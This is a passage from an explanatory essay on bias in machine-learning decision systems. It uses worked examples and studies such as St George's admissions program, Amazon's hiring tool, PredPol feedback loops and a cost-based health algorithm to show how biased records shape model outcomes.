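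Real files usually contain many more clues than an address. Ceccon and colleagues never gave their models the protected attribute, yet a 55-point gap between men and women still arose. They then trained a second model to predict each person's sex from the other columns. Given a random man and a random woman from the income file, it correctly identified which was which about 93% of the time. With chest X-rays, the figure was above 99%.

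The strength of these proxies largely determined how much harm the false labels did. In the two datasets where the other columns revealed least about race, even mislabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap. Those columns did not show whose labels were wrong, so the model became worse at finding positive cases in both groups. Similarly, if A and B lived evenly across the north and south of the town, everyone would score 7.5%, which is much too low.

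Deleting the column can also do harm. Suppose an employer's aptitude test understates the ability of one group by 10 points, but the employer measures later performance accurately. A model that has the group column can learn that a score of 60 in that group means the same as 70 in the other. Without the column, it has to treat a 60 as a 60. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, found this effect in simulated data: when the features were mismeasured for one group, blinding the model to group membership could introduce unfairness. The same column can therefore help a model to copy a biased label or to correct a biased feature. (Whether an employer may lawfully use it for the correction is another matter.)

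### Four faults in a record

The hospital's file and the aptitude test give wrong information about who is ill and who is able. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, call such a mismeasured label or feature "measurement bias". They distinguish it from "historical bias", where the data accurately record an unjust world, and "representation bias", where the data leave people out.

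| Fault | Example | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate record of an unjust world | A payroll file correctly lists the lower wages of women whom the firm underpaid | No |
| Mismeasured label | Doctors diagnose fewer of one group's cases | No |
| Distorted feature | One factory monitors its workers more strictly, so it records more errors per worker | No |
| Missing people | A hospital's file includes few women who had heart attacks | Yes, if the labels are right |

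They illustrate the last column with two colleagues. A medical researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker builds a model to choose lab technicians, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It favours men, so he also adds records of more women. His model doesn't improve, because the data now includes more women but still measures them by the same sort of ratings.

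A dataset can have too few records of some people, or none, for several reasons. A medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40 might include pregnant women in the right proportion, about 5%, and still contain too few for a model to learn much about them. Or a hospital might have data on an infectious disease only from patients who seemed ill enough to test. If those patients differ from everyone else with the disease, collecting more data in the same way will not fix the problem.

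Mismeasurement can also come from a label that is too simple. A college that wants successful students may train its model to predict grades, which leaves out other kinds of success. If some groups tend to succeed in those other ways, the model will score their members too low, even if every grade is correct.

Suresh and Guttag list four more sources of harm, which arise when people build, test or use the model. Developers may fit one model to groups that need different ones, train it for a goal such as compactness that lowers its accuracy for some groups, or test it on people unlike those it will be used on. An organisation may also use a model for a purpose it does not suit, as when judges set the length of a sentence using a score that predicts reoffending.

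The four faults in the table can be impossible to tell apart in a data file, though they are easy to tell apart in an example, where we can stipulate what happened. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which generates artificial data with equations by Baumann and others, notes that historical bias and measurement bias in the label are equivalent in those equations and differ only in where they come from.

The town's 100 and 50 recorded cases, for instance, could have a different explanation. Perhaps the doctors found every case, and group A had twice as many as group B because a factory polluted its water. The scores of 10% and 5% would then be correct, and group A would need more appointments. A hospital that raised group B's scores to match would take appointments away from the people the factory had harmed.

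### What the records are supposed to measure

To decide between these explanations, someone has to make an assumption about what the file leaves out. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave the best-known account of the choice. They distinguish three "spaces". The construct space contains people's true characteristics, such as diligence or health, the observed space contains what somebody measured, and the decision space contains the outcomes. Each space has a distance that measures how alike two people are. A decision rule *f* is fair if people who are truly alike get similar decisions, or in symbols

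*d*(*p*, *q*) ≤ ε implies *d*(*f*(*p*), *f*(*q*)) ≤ ε′

where *p* and *q* are two people in the construct space and ε and ε′ are small numbers.

(This is a demanding definition. If a college can only say yes or no, some pair of nearly identical applicants will always fall on opposite sides of the line, so by this definition no such rule is fair unless it treats everyone the same.)

Nobody can check the definition directly, because the file does not contain the construct space. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people make instead. "What you see is what you get" means that the distance between any two people in the records is close to the true distance. "We're all equal" means that the true characteristics have almost the same distribution in every group. People who assume this usually also suspect structural bias, where measurement distorts the differences between groups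 more than the differences within them. For example, researchers have found that some verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African Americans.

Each assumption calls for a different kind of model:

| | If the records are accurate | If the groups are equal but the records distort them |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people with similar records similarly | Fair | Discriminates, because it passes on the distortion |
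| Give each group similar outcomes | Unfair to some individuals | Does not discriminate between groups |

The hospital should give both groups the same share of appointments in the town with the careless doctors, but it should allocate appointments according to the records in the town with the polluting factory.

"We're all equal" can also be a decision about what should count. A college might accept that applicants from poor schools know less mathematics and still choose to treat the groups as equal, because it wants to reward potential and does not blame anyone for their school. Baumann describes a later amendment by Hertweck and colleagues that makes this choice explicit by adding a "potential space" for what people could have become. The welder whom employers kept out of an apprenticeship never gained the skill she could have had, a loss that Hertweck and colleagues call "life bias".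 Choosing between potential and present skill is much the same as choosing a starting point for measuring systemic discrimination.

Poe and El Mestari (2023) reject the whole scheme in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that the construct space is unknowable, so one can reach any conclusion about bias by choosing suitable assumptions about it. They also think the scheme encourages researchers to treat every difference between groups as an error, when many differences are real and an accurate model will reproduce them. They doubt that decision-makers always care about an abstract quality such as "creditworthiness", since a bank may care about loan defaults instead.

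They are right that equality between groups is not a safe default assumption, as the polluted town shows. A bank that only wants to predict loan defaults can also take its own records at face value, at least for the people it lent to. But no hospital wants to predict diagnoses for their own sake. Poe and El Mestari say that the way to fix inaccurate outcomes is to use a more representative sample or a better model. That would not help here, because the file already includes everyone in town.

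The real rate of illness in each group can sometimes be estimated. The hospital could test 200 randomly chosen people from each group for kidney disease. If about 40 were ill in each, it would know that the doctors had missed more cases in group B. The Michigan researchers similarly used the near-random assignment of cases to estimate the real risk to black and white children. Often nobody has made such a check, and then the choice of assumption matters a great deal.

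### When a model enlarges a disparity

A small gap in the records can become a large gap in decisions. Suppose the hospital uses the address-only model and offers an appointment to everyone who scores above 8%. Everyone in the north gets one and nobody in the south does, so 90% of group A and 10% of group B are offered appointments. The two groups have the same true rate of illness and their recorded rates differ by 5 points, but their appointment rates differ by 80 points.

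Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, call this disparity amplification. If *Y*′ is the true characteristic and *Ŷ* is the model's decision, both of them yes or no, a model amplifies disparity when

|P(*Ŷ* = yes | A) − P(*Ŷ* = yes | B)| > |P(*Y*′ = yes | A) − P(*Y*′ = yes | B)|

The comparison uses the true gap rather than the recorded one, so it usually requires an assumption too. Yeom and Tschantz use this to explain why people who agree that a model should not enlarge disparities still disagree about how to test whether it does.

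Someone who thinks the groups are equal should want demographic parity, which means the model selects the same share of each group. This always prevents amplification, but if the groups differ, it forces the model to make mistakes. For example, if 20% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, a model that selects equal shares can be right about at most 95% of people, averaged over the two groups.

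Someone who trusts the records should prefer equalized odds, which requires a model to select recorded positives at the same rate in each group, and recorded negatives at the same rate in each group. If the records are wrong, a model can pass this test and still enlarge the disparity. Suppose the hospital's model selects 80% of diagnosed people and 10% of undiagnosed people in both groups. It then selects 170 people from group A (80 diagnosed and 90 undiagnosed) but only 135 from group B (40 diagnosed and 95 undiagnosed), although the two groups are equally ill.

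Another popular test, predictive parity, fails whichever assumption is correct. It requires that people who receive the same decision have the same average outcomes in each group, for example that approved borrowers repay equally often. Suppose 80% of one group and 70% of another would repay a loan. A bank could approve 99% of the first group and 1% of the second, turning a 10-point gap in repayment into a 98-point gap in approval, and still pass. It would only have to choose the few people it refused in the first group and approved in the second so that, in each group, about 80% of those approved and about 70% of those refused would repay.

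Yeom and Tschantz think that neither extreme assumption is likely to be true, and propose α, the share of the recorded gap that is real. With the town's five-point gap and an α of 0.6, the model's selection rates could differ by up to three points. This is more realistic, but the file contains neither α nor the true rates, so people who disagreed about the two assumptions will disagree about α.

A model can also pass this test and still be very unfair. If half of each group is qualified, an employer could select all the qualified people from one group and all the unqualified people from the other. The selection rates would be equal, since half of each group would be selected. Yeom and Tschantz therefore say that their criterion can be used to find fault with a model but not to show that it is fair.

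### Bias in, bias out

So far, the discriminating doctors have put wrong labels in the file. If the label is job performance, a manager who discriminates in hiring instead leaves the rejected applicants with no label. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the bias can reverse in this situation.

Suppose 100 white and 100 black applicants have identical résumés. A manager interviews them all but keeps no notes. In each group, 20 interview very well, and 90% of them would be good workers. Another 40 do fairly well, and 60% of them would be good workers. The other 40 do badly, and 30% of them would be good workers. The manager hires white applicants who interview fairly well or better, but hires black applicants only if they interview very well.

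The manager therefore hires 60 white applicants, of whom 42 turn out to be good workers (70%), and 20 black applicants, of whom 18 do (90%). An algorithm that learns from these employees will predict that black applicants with this résumé are more likely to be good workers than white ones, although the true rate is 54% in both groups. It has no record of the interviews, so it cannot detect that the manager held black applicants to a higher standard.

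The result depends on what the company asks the model to predict:

| What the model learns to predict | Whose records it learns from | Score for white applicants | Score for black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a good worker | Only people the manager hired | 70% | 90% |
| Being hired | All applicants | 60% | 20% |
| Being hired and a good worker | All applicants | 42% | 18% |

A model copies the manager's bias if it predicts the manager's decisions or counts everybody the manager rejected as a bad worker. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in general, more bias against a group makes the model less favourable to that group with either of these labels, but more favourable with the first of the three kinds of label.

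Their main example is police searches. An officer biased against black people searches more of them, whereas a biased employer hires fewer. An unbiased officer searches only people who behave suspiciously, so a large share of those searched will have contraband. An officer who searches every black pedestrian will mostly find nothing, and a model that learns from those searches will rate black pedestrians as lower risks.

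They tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which included over 350,000 searches. They deleted some of the searches to simulate different levels of police bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated bias against black people increased, a model trained on the results of searches placed fewer of them in the riskier half of its predictions, while a model trained to predict the searches themselves placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the reversal can happen with realistic data, but it does not show that New York's actual records favoured black people, since the researchers added the bias themselves.

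The reversal requires three things. The outcome must be missing for people the decision-maker turned down or did not search. The decision-maker must hold one group to a different standard, as Becker's prejudiced employers do. And the decision-maker must have used information that is not in the file, such as the interviews.

It also requires accurate labels, the assumption most likely to fail, because the same manager may well rate the staff. If the manager marks down five of the 18 good black workers, only 13 of the 20 black workers (65%) will count as good, and the model will prefer white applicants again. Rambachan and Roth say they assume there are no such errors, and that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, might give different results.

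The model also needs data on applicants' race or other features that reveal it. Without them, it will give all 200 applicants the same score of 75%, because 60 of the 80 people hired were good workers. When the other features reveal race only partly, the gap can move in either direction. Deleting the race column to prevent discrimination may therefore remove a bias that would have helped the group the deletion was meant to protect.

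Even where the scores are accurate, past selection can make a later fairness correction fail. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) considers lenders who try to correct a model for fairness but have data only on people who got loans. Suppose that reliable borrowers of each race have credit scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 in equal numbers, and that loan officers used to accept white applicants from 60 but black applicants only from 80. The bank now wants to approve half of the reliable borrowers in each group. Based on its past borrowers, it sets a cut-off of 80 for white applicants and 90 for black applicants. The policy looks even in the bank's records, but when the bank applies it to all applicants, it approves half of the reliable white applicants and a quarter of the reliable black ones.

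## Admissions, hiring and police records

In many records, the outcome a model learns to predict is a person's decision. Admissions files record whom selectors wanted to interview, personnel files whom managers hired, and arrest logs whom officers arrested. A model that predicts these decisions well will usually repeat any discrimination in them. A computer program at a London medical school repeated discrimination in this way more than 40 years ago.

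### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. Staff rejected three-quarters of the applicants after reading their forms, and about 70% of those they interviewed got an offer, so the first reading mattered most. In the 1970s the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to do that reading, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between selectors.

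Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the official account of how an admissions program was developed. Its developer watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match, using every criterion they seemed to use. By 1979 its results matched theirs by 90–95%, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

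The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program deducted 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman.

In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, recalls passing an office in late 1986 where an administrator was using the program. He asked the administrator to change one applicant's sex and race on the screen. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman, and higher scores were worse. Only the man would have got an interview. Collier was writing 34 years later, but the 18-point gap he reports is exactly the sum of the program's penalties for sex and race. His test was an audit study with a sample of one, which was enough because the program always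 gave the same form the same score.

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported St George's to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission concluded in 1988 that the school had directly discriminated. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 applicants a year because of their race or sex. It later offered places to three people it had rejected. The commission chose not to serve it with a formal notice.

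The school had believed the program was safe because its decisions matched the selectors', but a program without the penalties might have matched them nearly as well. If that program had chosen the 60 wrongly refused applicants for interview instead of 60 others, it would have disagreed with the real program about 120 of the 2,000 applicants and agreed about the other 94%. High agreement with selectors is therefore poor evidence that a program is fair, even if the selectors themselves are fair.

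In the British Medical Journal editorial *A blot on the profession*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote that the program was "merely reflecting" bias already in the system. "Merely" seems too kind, because human selectors differ and an applicant might have got a fair one, while the program applied the same penalties to everybody. It also made people less likely to question the selection process. Internal reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules would make little difference. Collier says that a junior administrator raised the matter in 1984 and was told to keep it confidential.

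The program made the discrimination easy to prove, since anyone who read it could find the penalties. Other London schools still used human selectors, and some may have discriminated more. People with non-European names made up 12% of students at St George's but only 5% at Westminster Medical School. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing who applied, so the commission recommended that application forms ask about race.

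Writers on AI often describe St George's as an early case of biased training data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, says that the program learned from old admission files which characteristics went with success. That description fits modern machine learning better than it fits Franglen's program, because he set the negative weights by hand and almost certainly noticed them. An algorithm that fits its own weights can arrive at the same penalties without any programmer choosing them.

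### Amazon's hiring tool

This seems to have happened at Amazon, though the public evidence comes mostly from five anonymous people who spoke to Reuters. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them on CVs that Amazon had received over ten years.

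By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found but could not rule out bias from others. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

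Dastin's explanation, that most of the old CVs came from men, is incomplete. If 900 men and 100 women apply and a company hires 10% of each, a CV that mentions a women's chess club is as likely to succeed as any other, and nothing in that data would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalise it. A penalty would arise if the company had hired women at a lower rate. It could also arise if the models scored applicants by their resemblance to past applicants, most of whom were men. Dastin does not say what the models were predicting, so it is unclear which of these happened.

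Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. There were also reasons besides bias to abandon the tool. The models often recommended unqualified people, and some of Dastin's sources said the results were almost random. The tool is therefore a better example of how easily a model picks up proxies for sex than of an accurate model that reproduced Amazon's past hiring decisions.

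### Selective labels

A company could avoid copying its recruiters' decisions by training a model on how well people did after they were hired. But the applicants it rejected would have no label, like the borrowers the bank refused. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Courts have the same difficulty with bail. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 70 fail to come back for trial. Nobody knows whether the other 30 would have come back. The failure rate for the whole group would have been 14% if all of them had, and 44% if none had. If an algorithm recommends releasing one of the 30, the court's records can't show whether it is right.

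One can assume that the people a judge detained would have behaved like released people with similar files. That assumption fails if the judge noticed something that is not in the file, such as a threat made in court. Random assignment can help, as it did in the Michigan study of foster care, because a lenient judge releases some people a strict one would have detained. The most direct solution is to give some people a chance and see how they do, but employers seldom do this deliberately.

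### Hiring in order to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) estimated what would happen if an employer did this, using 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, finance and data science at a large US company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs alone, and 90% of interviews led to no hire.

The researchers built a conventional model of the kind most vendors seem to sell. It estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and chose those with the highest estimates. They did not train it to predict whom recruiters would interview, nor did they count applicants who were not interviewed as failures, because Rambachan and Roth had shown that such labels carry over the recruiter's bias.

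Their other model added a bonus for uncertainty. Its score was

score = *p* + 1.96 × *B*

where *p* is the estimated chance of being hired and *B* is larger when the applicant's characteristics are unusual among the people the model has learned from. Suppose that one applicant has an estimated chance of 12% and a *B* of 2 points, and another has an estimated chance of 10% and a *B* of 5 points. The conventional model prefers the first. The exploring model scores them 15.9 and 19.8 and prefers the second, because it has more to learn from that interview. When results come in, the model updates its estimates and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

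| | Company's recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those chosen who are hired | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Both models would have roughly tripled the share of interviews that led to a hire, but the conventional model would have more than halved the share of interviewees who were black or Hispanic. The exploring model would have more than doubled that share, with about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional model.

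Imitating the recruiters would have been worse than either. Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict whom the recruiters would pick. Among people who got interviews, its scores had almost no relationship with who was hired or, if anything, a slightly negative one. When this model and the conventional one disagreed about interviewees, the company hired 5–8% of the candidates favored by the imitating model and 17–20% of those favored by the conventional one.

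The estimates of 32% and 27% depend on selective labels, since the recruiters had not interviewed everyone the models chose. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data missed, but the recruiters had never met the applicants and saw little more than the researchers did. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the strictest recruiters did not have the best interviewees, as they should have if recruiters were good at spotting hidden quality.

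There are better reasons to be cautious about the diversity figure. Nobody ran the exploring model in the company. It could learn from one of its choices only if a recruiter had interviewed the same person, so it stayed uncertain longer than it would have in real use and probably kept giving larger bonuses. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from only those five. The bonuses would also shrink over time, and if the company did not hire the new interviewees at a good rate, the model would stop choosing people like them.

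The exploring model could also use race directly, which in the United States would expose an employer to a lawsuit for disparate treatment. It chose black and Hispanic people at almost twice their 13% share of applicants, while the Asian share of those chosen fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43%. A version without race, ethnicity or sex had an only slightly lower hiring rate, and 14% of the applicants it chose were black or Hispanic, still a larger share than under the recruiters.

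Even a perfect version of either model would only predict whom this company hires, and the interviewers who decide that may be biased too. The researchers found no sign that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers, but they had performance ratings for too few employees to show that the models selected better ones.

### What an arrest count measures

Police records have selective labels on a larger scale, because an offence that no officer sees and no victim reports leaves no trace at all. The expected number of arrests in a district is

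arrests = offences × chance that an offence leads to an arrest

The chance that an offence leads to an arrest depends largely on where officers are and what they are looking for. Suppose people in each of two districts commit 1,000 drug offences a year. If police catch 2% of the offences in one district and 10% in the other, they will make 20 and 100 arrests. A model given only the arrest counts cannot distinguish a district with more crime from one where police catch more of it.

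Police records depend more on what officers look for with some crimes than with others. Police learn of nearly all murders, because somebody finds a body. They learn of most burglaries from the victim. But a drug sale has no victim who wants to call the police, so the sales on record are mainly the ones officers went looking for.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac's "To predict and serve?" (2016) compared the Oakland police's records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived. The estimate combined a national health survey with a simulated population of the city. The estimated users were spread across Oakland, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-white and poorer areas.

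Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would happen so that police could patrol there. It kept choosing areas that already had many recorded crimes. It would have directed patrols at black people about twice as often as at white people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When they assumed that extra patrols would record 20% more crime wherever they went, the algorithm rated crime in those areas as even more likely.

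*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses the same data to compare the busiest area with another chosen at random. The records list 609 incidents in the first and seven in the second, while the survey-based estimates are 3.69 and 2.36 drug crimes per day. The first area therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents but only about 1.6 times as many estimated drug crimes. If both ratios are right, a drug crime there was more than 50 times as likely to be recorded as one in the second area.

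Some of that difference may be legitimate. The survey asked people about using drugs, while police are more interested in people who sell them, and open street dealing tends to be concentrated in a few places. Lum and Isaac's study also simulated software that Oakland did not use and applied it to a type of crime that PredPol said it left out. The study shows what the algorithm would do with data like these, but it is not evidence of how PredPol affected anyone.

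### Bias in stop records

Arrest counts can exaggerate how much crime a group commits. Records of police stops can also conceal discrimination by the police. Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo explained how in "Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing" (2020).

Researchers who want to know whether police use more force against black people often compare black and white people whom the police have stopped. Suppose officers see 200 black people and 200 white people, and in each group 100 are behaving very suspiciously and 100 only slightly so. The officers stop everyone who is behaving very suspiciously, but only the black people among the rest.

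| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious: stopped, and subjected to force | 100 stopped, 20 force | 100 stopped, 24 force |
| Slightly suspicious: stopped, and subjected to force | 0 stopped, 0 force | 100 stopped, 8 force |
| Force as a share of people stopped | 20% | 16% |
| Force as a share of people seen | 10% | 16% |

Officers stopped 100 black people whom they would have ignored if they were white, and used force against eight of them. These extra stops involved little force, so they lowered the average and made police look gentler with black people. The stop records leave out the people whom officers saw and ignored, so nobody can use them to calculate the rate of force among everyone officers saw.

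Knox and colleagues reanalysed about five million stops in New York, which the economist Roland Fryer had used in a well-known study of police use of force. They showed that even moderate bias in whom police stopped could make the usual method greatly understate the bias in their use of force. To correct for this, a researcher needs an outside estimate of how many stops would not have happened if the person had been white. Without one, the researcher can get only a range of possible answers from the records.

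Johann Gaebler, William Cai and colleagues replied in "A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination" (2022) that biased stops do not always ruin a study of what happens after the stop. If the file records how suspicious each person was, a researcher can compare black and white people who were equally suspicious. In the example, the researcher would compare the 20% and 24% in the first row and find that officers used more force against black people for the same behaviour. The method works as long as the file contains every relevant difference between the black and white people who were stopped.

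Knox and colleagues answered that this is unlikely when police have been using different standards to stop people. The disagreement is therefore more about the quality of the records than about the mathematics. Gaebler and colleagues' assumption is easier to defend for a prosecutor, who decides whether to bring charges mostly from a written file, than for an officer in the street, who sees a good deal that no form has a box for. Nor does their method count force against the 100 people who should not have been stopped, so it can underestimate the total harm even when it answers its own question correctly. (In the terms used for hiring, it measures direct discrimination in the second decision and leaves out what the first decision contributed.)

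### The feedback loop

In all these cases, the record is biased before anyone trains a model on it. Predictive policing can also make the record more biased, because the model's predictions determine where police look next.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police have recorded 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. Each day their only patrol goes to the district with the higher count, and it records one crime wherever it goes. After 100 days the counts are 151 and 49. The first district now accounts for about 75% of recorded crime instead of 51%, and the police have what looks like strong evidence that they were right to go there. They will never discover their mistake, because they never visit the other district.

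This rule is cruder than most real ones. Ensign and colleagues studied a less extreme version in which police choose a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. They modelled it as an urn containing one ball for each recorded crime, in one colour for district A and another for district B. Police draw a ball, put it back and visit the district that matches its colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

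If the districts have equal crime, the share of balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance. Starting from 51 and 49, it will usually settle between 41% and 61%. It won't reliably reach the correct 50%, however long the police go on collecting data.

If the districts differ at all, the outcome is more extreme. The chance that the next ball added belongs to A is

*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)

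where *n* is the number of balls and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The crime rate therefore counts twice, since it affects both how many balls a district already has and how quickly it gains more. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, police will eventually send all their patrols to B. An allocation in proportion to crime would send about 52%.

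The loop can be very slow. A rough calculation suggests that, if both areas start with 50 balls, B would not typically have 90% of the balls until police had recorded more than a trillion crimes. The loop is much faster when the gap in crime is larger or the software discards old data, as PredPol's did. In a simulation with Oakland's numbers, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the busiest area received essentially all the patrols within 1,000 days. When the researchers ran PredPol's own algorithm for a simulated year, its allocations fluctuated wildly and did not settle on the correct share. The proof shows that the method is unsound, but the speed and size of the damage depend on details of the software.

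### How to break the loop

The police could correct for where they have looked. If they send 90% of patrols to one district, they should expect 90% of the crimes they discover to come from there, even if both districts have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding discovered crimes in proportion to each district's share of patrols, so 90% from the first district and 10% from the second. Dividing each count by the number of patrols has much the same effect and wastes less data. In their simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the correct shares.

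Dividing by the number of visits would not work if the patrol never visited the second district, because that number would be zero. Some patrols therefore have to go to districts the model does not recommend. The table shows what happens if the patrol spends every tenth day in the district with the lower count.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes recorded at the start | 51 | 49 |
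| After 100 days, if every patrol goes to the higher count | 151 | 49 |
| After 100 days, if every tenth patrol goes to the lower count | 141 | 59 |
| New crimes per patrol, if every tenth goes to the lower count | 1 | 1 |

The raw counts are still badly skewed, but the last row shows that the districts are equal. This is like interviewing unusual applicants to learn about them, and it has a similar drawback if the model's prediction was right.

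The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record an offence wherever they patrol. If they search people in one district and give directions in the other, counting patrols will not help. Ensign and colleagues admit that their solution may fail in that case.

Police can also use crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where patrols go. This weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, giving equal weight to reported and discovered crimes would send B about 54% of the patrols, close to the correct 52%. In the two busiest areas of Oakland, the busier one would get about 60% instead of 57%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that an error remains, but it is small compared with sending every patrol to one place.

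Using victims' reports instead of arrests to predict crime assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere. In the United States, victims report fewer than half of violent crimes to the police, according to the government's victimisation survey, and people who distrust the police or fear deportation have reason not to call. In "The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems" (2021), Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often people in each district were victims and how often they reported it. A model trained only on victims' reports moved some of its predicted hot spots from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting to districts with less crime and more reporting. Replacing arrests with reports can therefore leave a neighbourhood with too few police instead of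 too many.

### Field trials in Los Angeles

The best evidence that predictive policing need not make arrests more unequal comes from a Los Angeles experiment, which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported in "Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?" (2018). Officers in three police divisions received a map each day of places to patrol. An algorithm drew the map on randomly chosen days, and a human crime analyst drew it on the others. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

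Arrests and crime were both more common at the places the algorithm chose. When arrests were adjusted for the amount of crime, the difference disappeared or reversed. An earlier paper on the trials reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. If patrols deter crime, a district that gets more of them should have fewer offences to record, which would counteract the feedback loop.

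These were real trials with random assignment, so they deserve more weight than a simulation on the question they tested. But they compared the algorithm with an analyst who used the same department's data. If the analyst's maps already sent too many officers to black and Latino neighbourhoods, the comparison would not have exposed an algorithm that did the same. The trials also concerned burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so they provide little evidence about drug policing. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, although this is not enough to dismiss a randomised result. Because the two kinds of map alternated within the same divisions, the study could not show how relying on one algorithm for years would affect the records.

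### Where these systems stand in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. That year the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Another company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells its own software for directing patrols.

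Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. Amnesty International found in "Automated Racism" (2025) that 32 UK police forces had used software to predict where crime would happen and 11 had used it to predict who would commit it. In August 2025 the government announced a crime map of England and Wales, due by 2030, which is meant to predict where offences will occur by combining data from police, councils and social services.

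Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. The ban does not generally cover predictions about places, the kind Lum and Isaac simulated. A police force in the EU may therefore still send a patrol to a street every night because it made many arrests there last year.

Hiring software has changed less in this respect than one might expect. Li and colleagues found no employer that used an exploring model, and nearly all the commercial tools they knew of learned from past applicants in the conventional way. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* make much the same complaint about training data that Collier made about Franglen's program, but they cannot go to an office and ask someone to change an applicant's recorded race.

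## Health, housing and credit records

The amount on a hospital bill depends on whether the patient could get to a doctor and what the doctor then did, although a record of spending looks more neutral than an arrest log, which records what police officers chose to do. House prices and credit histories likewise depend on who could get a mortgage or a loan. A model can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a group even if every entry is correct. Some groups also have less complete records than others.

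### Spending as a measure of illness

US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used examples at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients.

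The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. It asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

At the cut-off for the top 3%, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

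The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The problem was that black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

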